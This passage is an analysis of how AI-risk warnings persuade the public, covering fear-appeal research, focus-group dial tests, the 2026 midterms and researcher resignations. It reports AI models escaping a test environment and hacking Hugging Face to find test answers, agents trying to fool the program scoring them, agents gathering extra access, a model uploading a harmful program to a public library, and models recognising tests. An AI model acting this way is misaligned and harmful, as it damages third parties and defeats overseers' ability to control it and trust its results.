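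Financial interest is also a reason to discount reassurances about AI. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Sacks's background as an investor is equally relevant when he says that fears of AI are overblown. Kokotajlo's willingness to risk his shares makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it isn't evidence that he is right about AI.

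A motive matters less when the evidence doesn't depend on the speaker's word. Listeners can watch the recording of the boat, and other researchers can repeat the tests of flattery. Only Anthropic knows how much of its next model AI has written, so Clark's interest counts for more there. A speaker in his position could make the same case like this:

"In 2016, my colleagues and I trained an AI system to score points in a boat race. It never finished, because driving in circles and catching fire earned more points. AI systems today are far more capable, and we still can't always get them to do what we mean. I don't know how dangerous that will become. I work for a company that sells these systems, so I don't want you to rely on my word. I hope you'll ask your representative to make companies like mine publish the results of their safety tests."

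This version leaves out the creature, so it will probably get less attention. It also ends with a request a listener could carry out in a few minutes.

### Threat and efficacy

A **fear appeal** is a message meant to change minds or behaviour by describing a threat. Psychologists have studied such messages since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. *Appeal to fear in health care* reports that Janis and Feshbach found in 1953 that anxious listeners may stop paying attention, turn on the speaker, or forget and play down the threat. A critic isn't necessarily reacting this way, since people also attack a message because it is wrong.

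The best-known explanation of when fear works is Kim Witte's **extended parallel process model**. According to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*, it combines perceived threat with perceived efficacy. The process has three steps:

1. A listener judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems real, the listener considers whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could do it (self-efficacy).
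3. If both seem likely, the listener acts to reduce the danger. If not, they try to reduce the fear instead, for example by rejecting the message.

*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* calls these two responses danger control and fear control. Someone who hears about an infectious disease and can get vaccinated on Saturday is likely to try danger control. If no vaccine is available, their only relief may be switching off the news, which is a form of fear control.

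Clark's speech includes an example of fear without efficacy. One of his wife's relatives, a schoolteacher, had a nightmare about being stuck in traffic behind a car that wouldn't move. The teacher honked and screamed, but knew in the dream that it was a robot car and nothing could be done. Clark told the story to show that people already worry about AI. According to Witte's model, such people need a believable remedy more than another frightening description of AI.

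*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review of the evidence, supports fear appeals in general. It covered 127 articles, which included 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The experiments dated from 1962 to 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). Fear appeals had a fairly small average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received a fear appeal was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

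The effect was larger when the message told people that they could act or that acting would help, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign that it reversed without this information. Messages also worked better when they described the threat as both severe and personally relevant, and when they asked for a single action, such as a vaccination, rather than a lasting change of habit.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also examined the theory that reminders of death put people off. Of the 248 studies, 89 used messages that mentioned death. They tested three predictions from terror management theory about when such messages should work better or worse, and the data supported none of them.

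Only 71 of the studies measured whether people felt afraid, so fear may not always have been what persuaded them. *Threatening communication*, a stricter analysis, included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Such an experiment needs at least four groups, to test a strong and a weak threat, each with and without a convincing remedy. Only six studies qualified. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, by 0.31 standard deviations. Greater efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high, but by a larger amount, 0.71 standard deviations.

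The two analyses disagree about whether fear has any effect without a remedy, but both support including one. Researchers still disagree about other questions on fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that even health organisations are divided: the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, and the Drug Free Action Alliance opposes them.

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, in which fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people were vaccinated against tetanus. Individual messages can also backfire even if the average one doesn't. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an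 experiment in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

### Gloomy messages and nearer ones in 63 countries

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI than vaccination is, because no listener can solve it alone. Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven interventions in a 63-country experiment. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Another presented those consequences as closer in time and place and as affecting people like the participant. The control group read a literary passage.

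The researchers measured action with a deliberately tedious task. Participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for one real tree per completed page. About half completed all eight.

| Outcome | Gloomy message | Message that reduced distance |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Smaller gain, if any | +2.3%, the largest of the eleven |
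| Support for climate policy | Fell among people with low to moderate belief | Rose, but hardly among sceptics |
| Willingness to share information online | +12.1%, the largest of the eleven | Rose |
| Trees planted | Appeared to fall | Appeared to fall |

The gloomy message did the most to make people willing to share climate information, even among sceptics. But it reduced support for climate policy among people whose initial belief was below about 65 out of 100, which a campaigner who measured only sharing would have missed. Making climate change feel closer was safer. It raised belief even among people who started below 35, although it did little for their support for policy.

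Tree planting may have fallen because of the time the interventions took. Those that reduced it also took the longest, and people who have just spent several minutes on a survey may not want to search pages of numbers. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained. They suggest that reminders of a huge problem may make one person's effort feel pointless, as Witte's model would predict when efficacy is low. Their experiment can't show whether this was the reason.

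A more hopeful follow-up, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification*, found that making climate change feel closer consistently increased people's motivation to try to limit it. It also found some evidence that gloomy messages helped. The finding about trees is therefore a weak reason to give up on messages that make a risk feel closer, though it is still a good reason to measure action directly.

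### From vaccines and trees to AI

Health research probably applies only partly to AI. A vaccination campaign usually has an established threat, a trusted speaker and a remedy that protects the person who takes it. Experts disagree about the threat of extinction from AI, many of the best-known speakers on it work for companies that sell AI, and listeners can't protect themselves individually. A speaker can still make listeners confident that they can write to a representative, but it is much harder to convince them that the letter will help.

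The advantage of asking for a single action is more likely to carry over to AI risk. Signing a petition or asking for one specific law is a one-time act, more like getting vaccinated than dieting. Clark's advice to "force" companies to share data doesn't give people a single action to start with, while ControlAI gave lawmakers a statement to sign and then suggested other things they could do.

The climate results concern a collective problem, but the participants were already largely convinced, with an average belief in climate change of 85.7 out of 100. An audience for a warning about AI extinction is likely to include more doubters, and the gloomy climate message reduced doubters' support for policy. But climate sceptics have had decades to settle into their views, while many people who doubt that AI could kill everyone may not have thought about it. They could be easier to persuade, or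 could find the idea so strange that they dismiss it at once.

Fear may also be the wrong emotion to aim for. In Social Change Lab's trial with British adults, anger was the only emotion that predicted action on AI. People feel anger when somebody is responsible for a harm and could have prevented it, so Clark's imaginary Ford is more likely to provoke it than his creature, which evokes the fear of a child alone in a dark room.

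## Focus groups told of a real AI break-in, summer 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company to get a high score. Like the burning boat in Clark's speech, they pursued the score in a way nobody intended, but the boat harmed nobody. A few weeks later, Engagious, an American firm that tests political and corporate messages, told focus groups about the break-in. It had already tried to persuade similar groups by citing famous technology executives' warnings, with mixed results.

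Engagious held its sessions on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Both rounds included conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The firm published its conclusions but no scores, and it did not say who commissioned the work or how many people took part. The client probably favoured regulation, since the firm calls the optimistic case for AI the "opposition script".

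### How a dial test works

A dial test records people's reactions to a message while they watch it. Each participant turns a hand-held dial between 0 and 100 to show how much they agree with what they hear. According to Engagious' *Dial Testing Group vs. Focus Group*, the equipment reads every dial once a second and calculates the group's average. The moderator follows a printed script, writes down the average at the end of each sentence, and looks for sudden rises and falls.

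The blog that carries Engagious' *Why Testing Your Message Outside the Beltway is Crucial* (2019) describes a typical session:

1. Participants use the dials to answer questions about themselves and about what they already think of the issue.
2. They watch a filmed debate, usually between two actresses. One presents the client's message, and the other presents the best arguments against it.
3. They say which side they agreed with more, and sometimes answer the earlier questions again.
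4. The moderator replays the passages that caused the biggest reactions and asks people why they turned their dials.
5. The firm edits the script and usually runs another round.

Language that scores above 70 goes on a list of things to say, and language below 60 on a list of things to avoid. During the president's 2018 State of the Union address, for example, the average score among Republicans rarely fell below 50, but it did at the phrase "path to citizenship".

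The dials solve two problems with ordinary focus groups. People don't have to remember what they thought of a sentence they heard ten minutes ago, and a talkative participant can't sway the scores because nobody sees the others' settings.

As with MaxDiff scores, the average can hide disagreement. A score of 65 could come from ten people who mildly agree, or from five at 95 and five at 35. In a group of ten, two people who move their dials from 50 to 100 raise the average by 10 points, enough to move a sentence from the edge of one list to the edge of the other. The dials also measure agreement in the moment, which may not last after the session.

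### Three executives in the first round

In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Engagious doesn't explain the difference. Many conservatives were worried about AI's pace. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,559 Americans in the three days before the first session, and 56% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 68% of Democrats. The conservatives in the focus groups may have distrusted these particular messengers, since the argument relied on the word of three people who all sell AI.

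Famous names had worked better in ControlAI's briefings, but the list of names used there also included scientists with nothing to sell, and the lawmakers had time to ask about it.

A later poll gives a different impression of the executives' credibility. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, mid-September 2026) cited a finding that 60% of the electorate, and 65% of swing voters, thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". By then the break-in had been public for two months, which may have made the warnings easier to believe. People may also tell a pollster that an executive is truthful, yet remain unmoved by a script that uses that executive as its main evidence.

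### From conjecture to an event

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other people to use. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had deliberately reduced the safeguards that normally stop them. The test ran in a closed environment with no direct internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and stopped it.

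Platformer called this the first publicly known case of an AI system planning and carrying out such an attack by itself. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and wrote that AI agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The models obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's customer data was not affected.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
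|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| 28 and 29 July | Engagious holds its first round, as both companies publish more details |
| 13 and 20 August | Engagious holds its second round |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account, and two outside research groups publish theirs |

For the August sessions, Engagious removed the three executives from the script and explained in simple terms what had happened at Hugging Face and why it was worrying. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, though it had been in the news for weeks, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants had treated the dangers as conjecture in July, but in August they no longer dismissed them as implausible fear-mongering.

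Listeners can believe the story without trusting an executive's opinion of the future. Hugging Face, the victim, had no reason to invent the attack and reported it before anyone knew whose models were behind it. OpenAI then admitted that the models were its own. A suspicious listener could still find a sales pitch in OpenAI's statement, which mentions the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities".

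OpenAI's August account includes a clip of the boat race that Clark described. The boat race and the break-in are both examples of **reward hacking**, in which an AI system earns its score in a way its developers didn't intend. A speaker can explain how reward hacking works with the boat race, then use the break-in to show why it matters outside a game.

### Present problems first, rules last

Engagious recommends making the case for AI safety rules in this order:

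1. **Current problems:** jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. **Emerging problems:** the Hugging Face break-in.
3. **Future problems:** people causing a catastrophe with AI, people using AI to gain control over others, and AI threatening humanity by itself.
4. **Government action:** six specific rules, which the speaker presents as necessary because the leading companies are not taking safety seriously.

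Discussing current problems shows listeners that the speaker shares some of their worries. Engagious had expected from the start that a speaker would need this credibility before raising catastrophic risks. But the fact that a firm is hiring fewer graduates gives listeners no reason to think that AI could kill people, so a speaker who went straight from jobs to extinction would be asking them to take a separate claim on trust.

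The break-in fills that gap by introducing the idea that an AI system can cause harm no person intended. None of the current problems requires that idea, since employers can cut jobs and companies can collect private data with software that does exactly what they want. Engagious had not foreseen how much a real example would help.

Among the future problems, those caused by people come before AI acting alone, which matches what people already fear. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. With this order, listeners hear about the least familiar danger after they have accepted several others.

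The rules give listeners something to support after hearing about the threat. Research on fear appeals recommends this kind of efficacy message, although supporting rules is less specific than signing a petition or calling a representative. Engagious doesn't match the rules to particular dangers, but most of them correspond fairly clearly to one.

| Rule | Danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| The US Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks | Future catastrophes |
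| AI companies must report worrying incidents | Break-ins and similar failures |
| Companies must have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis | AI that people are losing control of |
| Stronger export controls on AI chips | Use of AI by rival countries |
| States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing | Depends on the law |
| Citizens have more say over data centres | Local costs of data centres |

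None of the six policies directly addresses jobs, even though jobs come first in the recommended story and ranked highest in the October 2025 message test. A listener worried about work would hear that worry acknowledged, then be asked to support a kill switch. A speaker should either offer a policy on jobs or open with another problem.

The kill switch also depends on someone noticing that it's needed. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. A duty to report incidents might have the same weakness, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

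A speaker who follows this order is more open about their aim than one who uses the spillover strategy, because they name both kinds of danger in the same talk and ask for rules on both. Soares would probably object to how long the speaker waits to mention extinction, but not to a lack of candour, as long as the speaker doesn't skip the third step when the audience looks sceptical.

### Support for rules without fear of catastrophe

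Participants in the first round supported all six rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. A person who doesn't expect a catastrophe may still want AI companies to report incidents, for the same reason they want food companies to report contamination.

Larger surveys fit this finding. In June, before the break-in, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. Of the 1,007 likely voters surveyed, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems.

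Quinnipiac's headline figures also imply that many people support rules without fearing extinction. The poll found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, while 73% were concerned about human survival. Even if everyone in the 73% supported the standards, the other 13% must have come from the remaining 27%, so about half of that group, or more, supported them.

If people back the rules anyway, a campaigner might leave out the catastrophe and avoid the hardest part of the argument. Engagious doesn't report testing a script that leaves out the catastrophe. Catastrophic risk may still affect how much people care about the rules, or whether they would accept stricter ones such as a ban on superintelligence. It's also easy to support a rule when someone describes it, and a voter who does may not remember it in November.

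The wording of the request mattered more to conservatives than to liberals. Conservatives accepted regulation "grudgingly" after hearing about the problems. In both rounds they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Liberals liked the specific measures too, but some expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

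Conservatives were more worried than liberals about other countries, especially China, getting hold of AI chips. Some conservative men feared that the United States would restrain itself while nothing restrained China, the objection Cruz and Vance had raised. But most of these men supported a binding international agreement. A speaker can therefore answer the objection by proposing such an agreement, instead of treating it as opposition to any limit on AI.

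### Science fiction and the word "dumber"

The August script acknowledged that the risk sounded like "science fiction" and "Hollywood". Participants responded by naming films and television programmes, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks the acknowledgement may have given participants a familiar point of reference.

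A reporter covering Hugging Face's 23-page report on the attack for Fortune (2026) made the same connection unprompted. The reporter described reading it on the underground and wondering whether the next passenger could see this "strange, stapled sci-fi novel". An audience is likely to think of films whatever the speaker does, so mentioning them first does little harm and shows that the speaker knows how the story sounds.

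Trippenbach and colleagues argued that such films make the danger seem less likely. If they are right, the break-in may counter that effect through the availability heuristic, because people would remember it as something that really happened. But Engagious added the break-in and the joke about Hollywood at the same time, so nobody knows whether the joke would help a speaker who had no real incident to follow it with. It could easily make that speaker's warning sound more like a film.

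Another change concerned a present harm. In July, the claim that "AI is making people dumber" did poorly because participants who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber. It also insulted the people it was supposed to persuade. Participants did worry about children's education and development, so the claim seemed believable when it was about somebody else.

Engagious replaced it with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better, slightly more so with liberals. The new phrase is harder to check, because researchers can measure whether people who use AI do worse on a test but have no agreed measure of dehumanisation. Its success suggests that more concrete claims don't always do better. Listeners could perhaps apply "dehumanizing" to how a company treats them, for example when a chatbot won't let them speak to a person, without admitting a fault of their own. The word also fits the concern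 for dignity that Trippenbach and colleagues heard when people talked about work.

### Everything else that changed in August

Engagious credits the break-in with making catastrophic risks plausible. That is a reasonable guess, but the two rounds differed in several other ways:

- The executives had gone, so conservatives no longer heard a message from people they may have disliked.
- The script acknowledged that the subject sounded like science fiction.
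- "Dehumanizing" had replaced "dumber".
- The sessions took place two to three weeks later, after more news about AI.

The break-in was also already public when the July sessions began, a week after OpenAI's admission, so they are not a reliable measure of opinion before the event. If Engagious recruited new people for August, as firms usually do, those people may have been easier to persuade.

An experiment could separate the effects of the two most important changes by randomly assigning people to one of four scripts: one that mentions the executives, one that mentions the break-in, one that mentions both, and one that mentions neither. If the script with neither did as well among conservatives as the one with only the break-in, dropping the executives would explain the improvement.

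Focus groups are too small for this. Suppose each round had 40 people and their scores typically differed from the average by 25 points. Even with random assignment, the difference between the rounds would have a margin of error of about 11 points, or about 15 for the 20 conservatives in each round. Detecting a difference of 5 points reliably would take roughly 400 people per script, or 1,600 in all.

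A larger test could run online instead of using hand-held dials. Dialsmith's *Moment-to-Moment Research Methodology, Offline and Online* (2021) describes a version in which people move an on-screen slider beside the video. Researchers could show the four scripts this way and ask the same people a week later what they remembered and whether they had done anything about it.

The script's win over the optimistic case is also hard to interpret. Participants didn't believe that AI would bring miraculous gains in health, food production and the economy, solve the problem of its own energy use, or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Engagious calls these arguments weak, although it usually tests a client's message against the best opposing ones. A more effective opponent might have pointed out that OpenAI had turned down its models' safeguards before the break-in, and asked what that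 had to do with the products people use every day.

Even so, the August sessions are useful evidence that a factual story can make some conservatives and liberals take catastrophic risk more seriously in one evening. Regardless of how the rounds compare, the horrified reactions and most participants' unfamiliarity with the story suggest that many Americans would find the incident alarming if someone explained it to them.

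### What to add to the story

"AI escaped and hacked a company" is accurate, but it leaves out facts that a listener would want. *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) reports the main ones, which are that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards and had told the models to complete a hacking test. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, told Nolan that the models had followed the goal they were given "in the cleverest way" they could think of.

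Those facts make a chatbot on somebody's phone less alarming. They are less reassuring about OpenAI, because the company had expected its closed environment to contain models whose safeguards it had weakened. A speaker can make both points in two sentences, so an opponent who later brings up the weakened safeguards will reveal nothing new.

Engagious uses the word "deception" in its summary of the incident, but the word should be used more carefully. Ó hÉigeartaigh said in July that there was no sign of the models scheming or trying to mislead their users. A month later, Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that outside investigators had found AI agents trying to trick the program that scored the test. It is accurate to say "they tried to fool the software that was marking them", but "they lied to the people in charge"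 would go further than that evidence.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's early reassurance that the models did not depart from their basic goal has also needed correcting. OpenAI later reported that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access that might help the group. Speakers who tell the story should therefore use the August reports, which came out after Engagious had finished its sessions.

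The speaker should also say which parts of the argument the incident doesn't support. It shows that current AI systems can do serious, unintended damage to a company's security, and that a leading developer can fail to contain them. The argument for extinction risk also requires that future systems be far more capable, pursue something incompatible with human survival, and defeat people's attempts to stop them. People did stop the systems involved in the July incident. As Nolan points out, OpenAI could still identify the model and control access to it, while a model that nobody could find or switch off would be a much harder problem.

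Before the July break-in, Anthropic had disclosed in April that one of its models escaped a closed environment when researchers instructed it to try, and OpenAI had reported a smaller escape in May. Having several cases makes it harder to dismiss the break-in as a fluke. But each took place during a company's own testing, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often AI in ordinary use will do something similar.

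### Electricity bills and accountability in the midterms

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, and AI played some part in the campaign. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* says that two years earlier, voters had encountered AI mainly through fakes, such as automated calls in Joe Biden's voice.

A candidate who blames data centres for higher prices can use electricity bills to talk about AI in concrete terms. Bills arrive every month, and households can compare them with last year's. But fuel prices and grid repairs also affect bills, so a household can't tell from the bill alone how much of an increase came from a data centre. Talking about bills also leaves out almost all of the original argument about advanced AI. A data centre uses just as much electricity whether its software is harmless or dangerous, so a voter can oppose it without any view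 on whether AI is safe.

A candidate can also talk about power and accountability. In CBS News' *Abdul El-Sayed says public oversight needed on AI* (2026), El-Sayed, Michigan's Democratic Senate candidate, said AI carried "a lot of real risks" and called for public oversight so that it wouldn't serve the few at the expense of the many. This message describes the risks less specifically than a bill does, but it gives voters somebody to hold responsible.

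Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The day after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. More than 30 measures to restrict data centres passed. These are the clearest evidence of people voting on something connected with AI, but they concern where companies may build, so they are weak evidence of what voters think of the technology.

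*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue as the most important for their vote. Less than 0.5% named AI or data centres, which fits AI's low salience in earlier surveys. This doesn't rule out an indirect effect, because someone who answers "the cost of living" may be thinking partly of an electricity bill. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, including the economy and corruption.

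The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* goes further and attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to their using voters' anxiety about AI. That is possible, but many voters who were anxious about AI voted Democratic for other reasons. To estimate the effect, a campaign would have to send leaflets about AI to randomly chosen households or districts and compare their votes with those of the rest.

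Campaign groups on both sides had reasons to exaggerate. Before the election, AI safety groups insisted that AI would change how people voted, while groups with industry backing accused them of preparing to take credit for other people's victories. Money also complicates the comparison. Leading the Future, a fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million, but Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that it received no new donations in the last full quarter before the election. Safety groups had meanwhile become major donors. A candidate who won after talking about AI might have won because of the message, the money behind it, or a swing to the Democrats that had little to do with either.

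Politicians may act on AI even if the issue changed very few votes, because they respond to what they believe voters care about. Before the vote, Hashim and colleagues reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, had said his party would bring the heads of AI companies before Congress if it won the House. If the hearings take place, lawmakers can ask about the break-in as well as jobs and electricity bills.

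## The public extinction warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when an AI model learns from huge amounts of data. Many of the best-known researchers who left AI companies with a public warning had worked on safety, while Coxon had helped make the models more capable.

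Coxon wrote in his first post, which Harici (2026) reproduced, that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, he had never posted on X before.

Colleagues at Anthropic backed him the same night, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee,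 the more concerned they are".

Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, who had earlier argued that regulation would put America behind China, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). By 16 September, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for slower development, while President Trump dismissed the warnings, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

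### Why the thread spread

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings but reached far fewer people. The first two rows below come from *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and the last figure comes from *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

| Researcher | Date | Warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
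| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in two days |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | More than 150 million in two days |

Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. But view counts don't show how many people a post reached, because X can count the same person more than once and a view does not mean that anyone read the post. Still, the thread clearly reached people who don't normally follow AI. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take it seriously.

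Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the line he quotes from it is about one company's priorities. Coxon wrote about everyone's death and gave a date. His bluntness may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Soares and Yudkowsky had put "everyone dies" on the cover of a book a year earlier.

Coxon himself thought it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to recent cases of AI models escaping their test environments, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. Lichtenberg adds that most Americans had turned against data centres only that February and March. Anger about electricity bills may have made people more willing to believe the worst of AI companies, though it isn't evidence of an extinction risk.

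Coxon also did some planning for the launch, giving the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups in advance too, but thinks nobody expected such a response.

A post's popularity can make it more convincing. Lichtenberg describes this as an **availability cascade**, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it to others, who find it more plausible in turn. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so you can't tell from the number of views whether Coxon was right.

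Coxon did very little to put his warning in present, practical terms, but the July break-in had already given readers a concrete example of AI doing something no person had directed. His success is therefore weak evidence that an abstract warning can work without such an example.

### The missing mechanism

After the thread spread, a friend who reports on the arts asked Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, for "any thoughts on the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Forlini realised that Coxon hadn't given her an answer to pass on. She complained that his post was vague, offered no proof and named no project that anyone could shut down.

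The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and predicted that the fear would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that Coxon had revealed no wrongdoing at either company. Axios took the warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

The critics were asking for an account of how AI would kill people, evidence that the companies had behaved badly, and something to do about it. Coxon's record differs across these three requests.

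#### How AI would kill people

Coxon gave more of an argument in interviews than in the posts that most people saw. The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a reprint of his interview with TIME, contains much of it. Put together with the rest of his thread and his other interviews, it runs:

1. AI companies use their models to help build better ones, so progress speeds up.
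2. The models become better than people at hacking, at research, and at gaining power and resources.
3. Developers still can't make the models reliably do what they intend.
4. Competition pushes companies to skip safety checks, and people lose control of the models.
5. The models could then kill everyone.

For the first two steps, Coxon cited recent results in mathematics. OpenAI had announced that about 10,000 AI agents, working in parallel for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. He feared that similar progress in AI research would lead to still faster progress.

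For the third step, he cited the July break-in and the fact that models now recognise when people are testing them. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he called this recognition "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

Hubinger's post contained only a number and an admission that there was no plan. He had written earlier that he expected developers to succeed if they only had to train away easily detected misbehaviour. Models that recognise tests make misbehaviour harder to detect, which helps explain his worry. Marks's reason, according to The Washington Times (2026), was that people can't program AI to behave a certain way, so it "frequently" and "severely" misbehaves.

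Anthropic published better evidence the day after Coxon resigned. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) summarises the company's review of four incidents in which its models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. In one, a model uploaded a harmful program to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. When researchers later replayed the test and told the model that its actions were affecting the real internet, it mostly stopped. The incident supports the claim that developers can't fully control their models, but the replay offers some reassurance that today's models usually respond to a clear correction.

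Lambert disputes the first step. He accepts that AI speeds up research, but argues that it remains weak at intuition and creativity, and that people and organisations will still limit how fast new models arrive. He may be right about the speed, but Coxon's argument only requires progress to outpace safety work, which could happen without an explosive acceleration.

The step from losing control of AI to extinction is the weakest part of the argument. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that he would expect people to lose control of a superintelligence permanently unless alignment became more robust. "If that happens then most people could die", he added, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He expected the loss of control but said only that deaths "could" follow, and that they would include most people, not everyone.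 Axios lists some ways it might happen, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or that copies itself and resists being shut down. A reader still has to imagine how these dangerous abilities would lead to extinction and why nobody would stop it.

#### Evidence against the companies

Coxon's first post said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, but he spoke more favorably of Anthropic in interviews. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. According to Gonzales, he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI.

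The two statements are compatible if racing is irresponsible no matter how careful a company is, which seems to be what Coxon meant. In a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *In the Immediate Future, There's a Chance We Could All Die*, he said that company leaders feel compelled to race because they don't trust their rivals to develop the technology safely. Critics who wanted leaked emails were therefore asking for proof of an accusation he wasn't making, though his wording made the mistake easy to make.

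Coxon's claim about what AI researchers believe has better support, since named colleagues confirmed it. Goedecke notes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that some readers explained the thread as a publicity campaign or an attempt to raise share prices. But Coxon had left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Lambert thinks a substantial group at the leading companies, though perhaps not a majority, shares Coxon's views. He also thinks working there distorts people's judgment, and describes a "religious energy", so colleagues could sincerely hold the same mistaken view.

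#### Something to do

Coxon's main request was that other AI researchers consider calling for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work. That left almost everyone else who saw the thread with nothing to do. Research on fear appeals suggests that a frightening message works better when it offers a remedy.

In interviews, he did propose that the leading companies at least agree not to speed up **recursive self-improvement**, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and OpenAI could start, and international agreements might follow. An arts reporter could ask her representative to support that, but only if she had found the interviews.

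The objection is therefore a fair criticism of the thread, which was all most people saw, but it applies to Coxon's position as a whole only on the final step, from losing control to extinction.

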